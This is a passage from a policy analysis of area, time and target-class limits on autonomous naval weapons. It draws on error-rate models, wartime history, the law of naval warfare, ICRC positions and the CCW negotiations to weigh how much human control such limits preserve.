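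The link could be much stronger at sea. Suppose the software never mistakes a neutral vessel in clear weather but mistakes 10% of them in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. Its average error rate is still 1%. The 20 boats make no wrongful attacks on clear days, but on a foggy day about 15 of them do. A commander whose test report gave only the average would not know this and might send the fleet out in fog.

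A cap on each boat also can't keep the fleet's total below 20. The boats would need to communicate to share a smaller cap, or the commander would have to send them out a few at a time and find out what the first ones hit.

Boats close together may still be able to exchange short messages when their satellite links are down, so one could confirm another's target. Jacques calculated that, for a pair of munitions, confirmation raised the chance of destroying the real target from 14% to 38% where false targets were common, because fewer munitions were wasted on the wrong object. It lowered the chance slightly, from 72% to 70%, where false targets were rare and the warheads powerful. Jacques treated the two judgements as independent in these calculations. Two boats that view a ship from the same side with the same software may make the same mistake, so Jacques recommends different approach directions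 for weapons that search the same area.

### Which way the assumptions err

The calculation simplifies a good deal, and some of its errors partly cancel.

| Assumption | If it is wrong, the real chance of attacking the destroyer | If it is wrong, the real chance of a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| The boat searches at random | Is higher if the boat searches in an orderly way | Changes little, since new ships keep arriving |
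| The destroyer stays in the box and doesn't avoid the boat | Is lower | Is higher, because the boat keeps its missile for longer |
| Neutral vessels move at random | Is unaffected, unless the destroyer hides among them | Is higher near a shipping lane and lower away from it |
| Each look at a ship is independent of the last | Is lower, because the software may miss the destroyer every time | Is lower for a single boat, but mistakes come in clusters |
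| The missile hits the ship the boat chose | Is lower | Is higher |

The 12% chance of a wrongful attack in 24 hours assumes that the software's errors are independent each time it looks at a vessel. This assumption matters for vessels that stay in the box. If the same ten fishing boats stayed all day, and the software either always or never mistook each one for a target, the chance would be 7%. Merchant ships pass through in about three hours, so 12% is the closer estimate for them.

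The largest uncertainty is the error rate. If the true rate were 3%, the risk would nearly triple, a bigger change than most of the corrections in the table would make.

### Why limits tend to widen

A three-hour patrol that finds its target one time in seven will disappoint the people who ordered it. They know every time a destroyer gets past, but wrongful attacks are rare and their side may not see them. After a few failures, a longer patrol looks like the obvious remedy.

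Enemy tactics can also push a commander to loosen each limit. Enemy captains who know roughly where the permitted area is can sail around it, so the commander enlarges it. If they know how long the weapon is authorized to operate, they can wait outside the area until the authorization expires, so the commander extends it. The enemy can also sail warships among merchant ships or move troops in civilian ones, and the commander must then broaden the target class or let them pass.

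Each change may be reasonable by itself, but their effects multiply. If the destroyer is absent, the expected number of wrongful attacks is roughly the number of neutral vessels the boat meets times the chance of mistaking each one for the destroyer. If the commander doubles the length of the patrol, moves it to water with twice the traffic and accepts twice the error rate, the expected number rises eightfold. Enlarging the box in water with the same density of traffic does not increase mistakes per hour, but it makes the destroyer harder to find, which creates pressure for a longer patrol.

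Repeating a short patrol extends the search without extending the time limit. In this model, eight three-hour patrols have the same chance of finding the destroyer as one 24-hour patrol, ignoring travel time. They also carry the same risk, unless someone uses the breaks between patrols to check whether the destroyer is still thought to be there and cancels the remaining patrols if it isn't.

### The American order of December 1941

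The US Navy loosened its limits on submarine attacks in stages before it entered the war against Japan, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the historian and submariner Joel Ira Holwitt. In December 1940, a war plan let the commanders of the Pacific and Asiatic fleets declare "strategical areas" and bar merchant ships from them. The fleets could capture ships that entered, but not sink them. In February 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the Navy's top officer, told the Asiatic Fleet's commander to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas. This removed most of the limit on target type but kept the limit on area.

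The waiting period shrank next. In October the plan was to authorize unrestricted attacks within a week of the outbreak of war, and by late November it was to authorize them immediately. On 7 December, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Stark ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. The order specified an enemy but no area or end date.

This supports the claim that limits widen, but disappointing patrols can't have been the cause, because the Navy dropped its limits before any of its submarines had tried to fight Japan under them. Its planners expected the existing rules to fail. Those rules required a submarine to stop a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it, which meant surfacing near a ship that might be armed.

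The wider limits were very effective. In *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, Holwitt (2009) counts 1,113 Japanese merchant ships and 201 warships sunk by US submarines. Limiting the target class to warships would have excluded 85% of these ships. Any navy that proposes a narrow target class for an autonomous weapon has to answer commanders who know that figure.

Nobody set a new limit after that. In late 1943 Slade Cutter, who commanded the submarine *Seahorse*, sank three Japanese sampans (small fishing boats) in three days and left no survivors. Disgusted, he asked the head of the Pacific submarine force, Admiral Charles Lockwood, what to do about such boats. Lockwood answered, "let your conscience be your guide." Cutter stopped attacking them, but other captains continued. A captain could choose to spare boats that the order allowed him to sink, but an autonomous boat with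 the same order would have kept sinking sampans until it ran out of ammunition.

As Japanese ships became scarce in 1945, Lockwood sent submarines into the mined Sea of Japan to find more. One of them, *Spadefish*, sank the Soviet ship *Transbalt*, killing five of its crew. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the Pacific war. The submarine's patrol report described the ship as unlit and off its designated route, according to On Eternal Patrol's *Soviet Ship Transbalt*.

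### The case for wide limits in empty water

Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, point out that the order of 7 December was secret and so gave neutral states no warning. Although the *Transbalt* was an exception, they consider the danger to neutral shipping "more theoretical than real", because there was hardly any in the Pacific apart from Soviet ships crossing the north of the ocean.

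The calculation supports them on neutral vessels. If the destroyer is absent and the patrol boat's box contains a neutral vessel only a tenth of the time, the chance of a wrongful attack in 72 hours is 0.4%, compared with 33% when the box contains ten. With so little traffic, even a permission lasting weeks would carry less risk than one day in a busy box. Where there is more traffic, a public warning might help. If it persuaded nine of the ten vessels to stay away, the 72-hour risk would fall to 4%.

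This is a strong argument for wide limits if the water stays nearly empty and the few remaining ships look like ordinary traffic. They may not, because ships that ignore or miss a warning are more likely to be lost, damaged or sailing without lights, as the *Transbalt* was. If the software mistakes 10% of such ships for destroyers, one of them poses as much risk as ten ordinary ships, and the warning has not reduced the overall risk.

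An area without neutral ships may still contain people whom the attacker does not want to kill. In January 1943 the US submarine *Wahoo* sank the transport *Buyo Maru*, the kind of target that the order allowed, and the submarine's crew then fired on survivors in the water. The submarine's captain took them for Japanese troops, but many were Indian soldiers of the British army, captured at Singapore. Holwitt reports that 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died in the sinking and its aftermath.

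### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

Published plans for defending Taiwan with drones test the claim differently, because the invader has to come to the defender. According to Asia Times, Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, described a plan in 2024 to turn the strait into a "hellscape" of drone swarms that would buy time for American and allied forces to arrive. *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, presents a version for Taiwan's own forces that combines aerial, surface and underwater drones with mines, artillery and mobile air defences. It calls for thousands of drones and would concentrate on Chinese forces while they cross the strait and land, when they are most vulnerable (Breaking Defense's *Taiwan should create drone swarm asymmetric hellscape to blunt Chinese invasion* (2026)).

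The Hellscape concept for defending Taiwan doesn't need wide limits on area or time. Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan* describes four layers of defence, the outermost starting 80 kilometres out. An invasion fleet can't go around the strait or wait until the defenders' permission to attack expires without postponing the invasion. Near the beach, people can see the targets. In the scenario for this plan in War on the Rocks, landing craft spend their last ten minutes within sight of defenders who attack them with small drones and short-range missiles.

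The outer layer is the difficult one, because long-range attack drones and drone boats would look for ships over the horizon there, perhaps after losing their links. Suppose 1,000 one-way drones each search the 3,600-square-mile box for half an hour, at 60 knots with a search width of two miles. The box holds 200 invasion ships and 200 civilian vessels, and the software is as good as the patrol boat's. About 950 drones would attack something and about ten would hit civilian vessels, which would deter few commanders facing an invasion.

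If the alarm was false, and the fleet was only on exercise and had turned for home, the same 1,000 drones would make about 33 attacks, all on civilian vessels. China often holds military exercises around Taiwan, so a false alarm is a real possibility, and China might even try to cause one.

The invader can also make targets harder to tell from civilian vessels by carrying troops in ferries and sending small craft in among fishing boats. If the defenders respond by accepting a 10% chance of mistaking each civilian vessel for a target, the drones make about 95 wrongful attacks in a real invasion and more than 280 in a false alarm. The short search time doesn't protect civilian vessels here, because so many drones are searching at once. Taiwan could reduce the danger by launching the drones in separate waves and having people confirm before each one that the fleet is actually crossing, so that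 a mistake about the first wave doesn't commit the rest.

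## Whether the limits satisfy the law and keep a human in control

The law of war places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, but it sets no permitted error rate. So if the patrol boat's commander expects one attack in ten to hit a neutral vessel, that figure alone does not make the patrol lawful or unlawful. A court would look at what the commander knew before signing the authorization, what more the commander could have found out, and whether a tighter limit or another weapon would have spared civilians.

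### The commander's duties

Four legal duties apply to an authorization signed in advance. Under distinction, the boat may attack only military objectives. Under proportionality, the commander may not launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify targets and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. The commander must also cancel or suspend an attack if new facts show that it would be unlawful.

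Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on these duties, binds China but not the United States, and its rules on attacks cover fighting at sea only where it may affect people or property on land. In a battle between ships, both navies would mainly have to follow customary law, which the *San Remo Manual* of 1994 restates. The manual allows missiles that fly over the horizon, provided that their users meet the ordinary standards for telling targets apart, so an attack can be lawful even if nobody on the attacking side can see the ship. The manual is being revised. The United Kingdom reports that experts worked on a first set of its rules in September 2025 and planned to meet again in 2026.

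The Global IHL Initiative's *Naval warfare*, which Egypt, Indonesia and the ICRC published in September 2026 after consulting states, creates no new obligations. It restricts attacks on merchant ships, ferries, fishing vessels, and state vessels other than warships and naval auxiliaries to the time when they qualify as military objectives. That rule could cover China's coastguard cutters, the largest of which are about 165 metres long, between the lengths of the two destroyer types in the boat's target class. But the coastguard answers to China's Central Military Commission, so a US lawyer could argue that its cutters belong to the armed forces. The boat can only measure the hull, so the commander has to settle the cutters' status before launch.

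| Duty | What the commander can settle before launch | What can change after the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The target class | A ship surrenders |
| Proportionality | A minimum distance between the target and other vessels | The value of sinking the target, or the number of civilians nearby |
| Precaution | The choice of weapon, the box and the traffic check | Headquarters gets better information than the boat has |
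| Cancelling or suspending | An expiry time, and conditions in which the software calls off an attack | The commander finds a reason to cancel but can't reach the boat |

Proportionality is the hardest of these to turn into a number. One method is to forbid an attack if any other vessel is within, say, two nautical miles of the destroyer. In a 60-mile-square stretch of the Taiwan Strait with 50 merchant ships and 150 fishing boats scattered at random, that rule would block about half the attacks. In an area of the same size in the open Philippine Sea with two merchant ships, it would block fewer than one in a hundred. Because nobody will be there to judge the actual case, the commander has to choose the distance for the worst case the authorization allows, perhaps a full ferry passing a destroyer of little military importance.

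The commander also has duties after an attack. *The humanity compass* (Smit and Thynne, 2025) includes protecting the wounded, sick and shipwrecked among the obligations of states at war. Under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, the parties must take all possible measures to search for survivors after each engagement. If the boat is out of contact when it sinks a Chinese destroyer, which carries around 300 people, the commander won't know that there is anyone to rescue. The boat has no room for survivors, but it could broadcast the position of the sinking on an emergency frequency. This would reveal the boat's own position, so designers have a reason to leave the feature out unless the navy requires it.

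### Declared zones

An area limit is an instruction to a weapon, whereas a declared zone is a public warning to shipping and does not change which ships a navy may lawfully attack. Navies have often acted as though it did. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone and announced that it would destroy enemy merchant ships found there. It did much the same in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that sinking neutral merchant ships without warning in such zones was illegal. However, it did not base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because Britain and the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

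The *San Remo Manual* accepts zones only as an exceptional measure. The same law applies inside and outside a zone. The zone's extent, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The state that declares it must publish its boundaries, dates and restrictions, and must give neutral ships safe passage where the zone would seriously obstruct access to a neutral port. A merchant ship that enters without permission remains a civilian ship. The US Navy's handbook for commanders also states that a protected ship keeps its protection when it crosses "an imaginary line drawn in the ocean".

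Britain's zone in the Falklands War met most of these conditions. From 30 April 1982, after two days' notice, Britain barred ships and aircraft supporting the Argentine occupation from a circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the islands. The circle was about 35 times the area of the patrol boat's box, but few neutral ships used those waters. On 9 May British aircraft attacked the Argentine trawler *Narwal* inside the zone, killing one of the crew. The trawler had a naval officer on board and was gathering intelligence on the British fleet, which was a much better legal ground for attacking it than its presence in the zone.

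The two best-known attacks outside the zone show that being outside it did not keep a ship safe. On 2 May the British submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* about 35 miles outside the zone, killing 323 people. The attack remains controversial, but the cruiser was a lawful target inside or outside the zone, and Britain had warned in April that it might act against threatening warships elsewhere. On 8 June Argentine aircraft bombed the *Hercules*, a neutral, Liberian-flagged tanker sailing in ballast nearly 500 miles from the islands. If *Conqueror* had been an autonomous weapon with an area limit matching the published zone, it would not have attacked the *Belgrano*. Commanders may therefore want the area limit to differ from any zone they announce, and the law allows this as long as the weapon attacks only lawful targets.

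In the war between Iran and Iraq, both sides treated zones much more like permission to fire. In August 1982 Iraq declared an exclusion zone around Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, and its aircraft attacked tankers of many flags there. Pilots often fired Exocet missiles at a large radar echo without identifying the ship. This combined an area limit with the target class "large surface ship", and the combination protected civilians as poorly as that class would on the patrol boat. Lloyd's of London counted 546 commercial vessels damaged and about 430 civilian seafarers killed in attacks by both sides during the war.

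In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft also hit an American warship, the frigate USS *Stark*, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologized, calling the attack a mistake, and the two governments disagreed about whether the frigate had been inside the Iraqi zone. Under the rule in the *San Remo Manual*, being inside the zone would not have made a neutral warship any more lawful a target.

The patrol boat's box is small and short-lived enough that a US commander could probably justify declaring it a zone in the open ocean. In the Taiwan Strait, a box spanning most of the channel would need a safe route through it. Two manuals differ on boxes in a neutral state's exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 miles from its coast. The *San Remo Manual* requires a navy to have due regard for that state's rights there, such as fishing and offshore drilling. The *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval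 Warfare* (2023), from the US Naval War College, assumes that customary law contains no such requirement. If the Philippines stayed neutral, a commander following the *San Remo Manual* would have to consider whether three days of armed patrol east of Luzon would drive away the Philippine fishing fleet. Under either manual, the patrol boat could not attack the fishing boats.

### Is a three-day patrol one attack?

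Most of the four duties apply to an "attack", so it matters whether the patrol is one attack, which the commander assesses once, or several, each needing its own assessment. The ICRC admits that lawyers disagree. In its October 2025 position paper, it argues that a separate attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular target, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon.

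The ICRC treats the attack as beginning when a person activates the boat, even though the boat may not find its target until seventy hours later. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and that no person takes part in selecting the target after activation. If the attack began only when the boat detected a ship, nobody would be in a position to make those assessments. The ICRC finds a precedent in the 1996 rules on landmines, some of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

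This means that both of the attacks the patrol boat's cap allows would begin at hour zero. Before launch, the commander has to assess every strike the boat might make anywhere in the box at any time in the three days, allowing for changes a reasonable person could foresee. The two strikes also need separate proportionality assessments unless they serve one larger operation. If both were part of stopping an invasion fleet, the commander could judge each one's military value in light of the whole operation. Strikes on two destroyers that happened to pass on different days would need separate assessments.

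Assessing the patrol as a single attack would hide the risk in its last hours. In the earlier example, with ten neutral vessels and an even chance that the destroyer is there, about a third of attacks over the whole patrol would hit a neutral vessel, but by the end of a fruitless search 81% would. If a commander has to justify each possible strike separately, the lower risk in the first hours can't justify a strike in the last. It is hard to see how anyone could claim to have taken every feasible precaution while permitting a strike that would probably hit the wrong ship, so judging each strike separately leads to a much shorter time limit.

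The opposing view is that the law binds the commander at the last point when control is feasible. The duties fall on people, who can do only what is possible with what they know. After the Second World War, an American tribunal applied that principle to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because the destruction had seemed necessary given what he knew. Advisers to the Dutch government took a related position on autonomous weapons in 2015. They held that people exercise control by deliberately choosing the target, weapon, place and time before launch, and did not require that a person be able to intervene afterwards. On this view, the commander of a boat that has lost its link has met the duties if the authorization was reasonable when the link last worked.

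The two views imply different duties when the commander learns something new after hour nine. Suppose headquarters finds out at hour twenty that ferries evacuating civilians will cross the box that night. On the ICRC's reading, the attacks are already under way, so the commander must do everything feasible to cancel them, for example by broadcasting a cancellation on very low frequency or sending an aircraft close enough to reach the boat by radio. On a strict version of the opposing view, the commander's duties over the boat ended at hour nine. A general duty to take care to spare civilians would remain, which might mean warning the ferries on an open channel and giving away the boat's presence.

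That strict version has a serious flaw, because a commander with a worse radio would have fewer duties. A navy could reduce its legal exposure by choosing weapons it can't recall. Defenders of the view can answer that a commander who expects to lose contact must allow for it at the last point of control by setting tighter limits. That is a good answer, but it brings them close to the ICRC, since both would then require the commander to look ahead over the whole period without contact. The answer also gives a legal reason for the renewals described earlier. Each renewal is a new point of control, with an assessment based on newer information, and with six-hour renewals nobody has to predict the shipping three days ahead.

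The ICRC's position also has a weakness, because the ICRC wants the commander to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, and nobody can guarantee that for a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty about the weapon's effects, which a careful commander could achieve. How much certainty is reasonable remains open, and lawyers might disagree in good faith about whether a 2% risk of hitting a neutral vessel is acceptable.

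### Cancelling an attack without a link

Under the *San Remo Manual*, an attack must stop as soon as it is apparent that the collateral harm would be excessive. The customary rule that the ICRC cites also requires an attack to stop if the target turns out not to be a military objective. Neither rule requires the impossible, so a commander who tries to cancel an attack but fails because the enemy is jamming every frequency has not broken the duty to cancel.

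The harder issue is whether the commander should have chosen a weapon that might become impossible to cancel. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a crewed frigate could have patrolled the same box and checked each target, the rules may require the commander to send it. The navy would reply that feasibility includes military considerations, and that a frigate within range of Chinese missiles puts some 200 sailors at risk. That argument is strong near Taiwan but much weaker in a rear area, where the main reason for using an autonomous boat might be that it costs less.

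The software can call off some attacks by itself. For example, if a ferry comes within the minimum distance after the boat has fired, the boat could signal the missile to dive into the sea, provided the short link between them still worked. The ICRC considers such features useful but insufficient, writing that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". This is a direct objection to relying on a mission file alone. The duty to cancel covers anything that becomes apparent, but the software can react only to changes that someone anticipated and that its sensors can detect.

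The ICRC does not conclude that every weapon without a link is unlawful. It wants new rules to require supervision and a means of switching the weapon off "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this isn't feasible, it wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes the weapon. The patrol boat's lapsing authority might meet this last requirement if it also made the missiles safe. But the ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, which rules out both the box with ten merchant ships and the box with two. These are proposals for a treaty, though the ICRC thinks much of their content follows from existing law.

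### What states agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Limits like those in the boat's authorization came up early in the talks. In 2023 the convention's expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

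By December 2025 the group had a fuller draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called on states to limit the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It also called for keeping each weapon within a defined perimeter, preventing its software from significantly changing the mission parameters without human involvement, and providing a means of timely deactivation, self-destruction or both. The patrol boat's mission file fits this list closely, except that a boat out of contact is hard to deactivate. But the measures were recommendations, worded with "should" rather than "must", and like the Pentagon's directive they set no maximum area or duration. Limiting these weapons would have depended more on the draft's separate prohibition on using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

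The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to states the following week, as recorded in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report kept a description of autonomous weapons, the prohibitions that follow from existing law, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. Italy noted that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly, which could include control through limits set before launch.

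The description covers the patrol boat. In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before the adoption, the chair made much the same distinction as the Pentagon's directive. Under this distinction, a formation that the people planning the attack have identified is a "specific group of targets", but a weapon that itself selects which members of a class to attack counts as autonomous.

Several safeguards were removed on the last day of the talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for attention to ethics were also removed, according to 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account of the same report. Each of the two countries brought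 roughly ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. In August the ICRC had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some of those that American diplomats removed.

It is less clear whether the December wording on target types, duration, area and number of engagements survived. The chair told states that the report specifies how people exercise control and lists measures for doing so. France named several missing points, including the limits on software changing its own mission parameters, but did not mention the limits on area and time. But Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, which could include the area and time limits. Even if the wording survived, the report does not bind any state, and Turkey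 put on record that references to control do not mean constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### The decision to keep talking until 2028

The next step was a conference of the convention's members in Geneva in November. On 29 October, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, and a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

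The consensus rule let a single objecting state outweigh all the others. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone from the text by about 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

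The governments had given the reasons for their positions in September. Russia said that existing law covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how people control the weapons. The United States praised the report but wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported developing rules within the convention and a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted negotiations to begin. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything, and Switzerland was willing to combine binding rules with political commitments.

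Until at least 2028, a US or Chinese commander who sends out an autonomous boat will probably face no treaty limit on the size of the area it patrols or the length of its patrol, beyond existing general duties. States that want further limits could negotiate them elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, but neither the United States nor China joined that treaty.

### Do the limits amount to human control?

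People can be uneasy about who controls a patrol even when it is lawful. Supporters of limits set in advance hold that a person who chooses the area, the hours, the target class and the number of attacks has decided everything that matters. Robert Work, as mentioned earlier, makes this kind of argument. Such a commander may control the outcome better than an admiral who gives a submarine captain broad orders and hears nothing for a month. The autonomous boat won't exceed its orders out of anger or ambition, or cross its boundary to reach a tempting target.

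This argument is persuasive for a short patrol in nearly empty water. But the submarine captain could also do less than the orders allowed, as Slade Cutter did when he stopped sinking sampans. The longer the patrol, the more situations arise in which a sensible person would hold fire but the autonomous boat would attack. The argument therefore depends on the commander foreseeing nearly all of those situations, which is plausible for a three-hour patrol but much less so for one lasting three days.

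Others accept limits only if a person also supervises the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that most circumstances call for all three types of control. Limits address the dangers that planners foresaw, while a supervisor can respond to unforeseen events, such as a distress call or a sudden ceasefire. A supervisor also makes it more feasible to meet the duty to cancel an attack.

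Human supervision can fail even when every communications link works. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had one of the most advanced combat systems afloat, and its data showed the airliner climbing. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain approved the attack. A person watching six boats at once might do no better. Removing the supervisor would not necessarily reduce mistakes, however, because software that mistook the airliner for a fighter would also have fired.

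The military objection to compulsory supervision is that an enemy could then disarm the boats by jamming them, and this is harder to answer. One compromise is to require supervision whenever it is feasible and allow a short, tightly limited period without it, which is roughly what the ICRC's fallback of self-neutralization permits. Anyone who considers supervision essential then has to explain why even one six-hour renewal period without it is tolerable. The best available answer is that much less can change in six hours than in seventy-two.

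The most demanding position is that no limit can replace a person's judgement about a particular attack. The deleted Geneva text came close to this by requiring people to review targets before a strike. Supporters of this position point out that the law refers to the advantage of destroying a specific object in the circumstances at the time. When the boat fires at hour fifty, nobody has made that judgement about that ship, because the commander only approved a rule that the ship happened to fit. Some of these critics see the same moral problem even if the boat makes no mistakes, because a few hundred people on the destroyer die without anyone having decided that they, in particular, should.

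Applied consistently, this would rule out much of what navies already do. The crew that lays a mine never judges the ship that hits it, and a captain who fires a homing missile over the horizon may not know exactly which ship in a formation it will strike. Warships are also the easiest targets to judge in advance. An enemy destroyer under way in wartime nearly always offers a definite military advantage, and in the open ocean there is seldom anyone else close enough to be hurt. An advance judgement about all such destroyers would usually match the one a person would make about each of them at the time of attack.

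The two sides disagree over whether "usually" is good enough. The judgement is wrong for a destroyer that has surrendered or is picking up survivors, and for every destroyer after a ceasefire. Those cases are rare, but they are the ones in which a person's judgement would have made a difference, and the commander can't exclude them by setting a smaller area or choosing a better target class. A shorter time limit makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.
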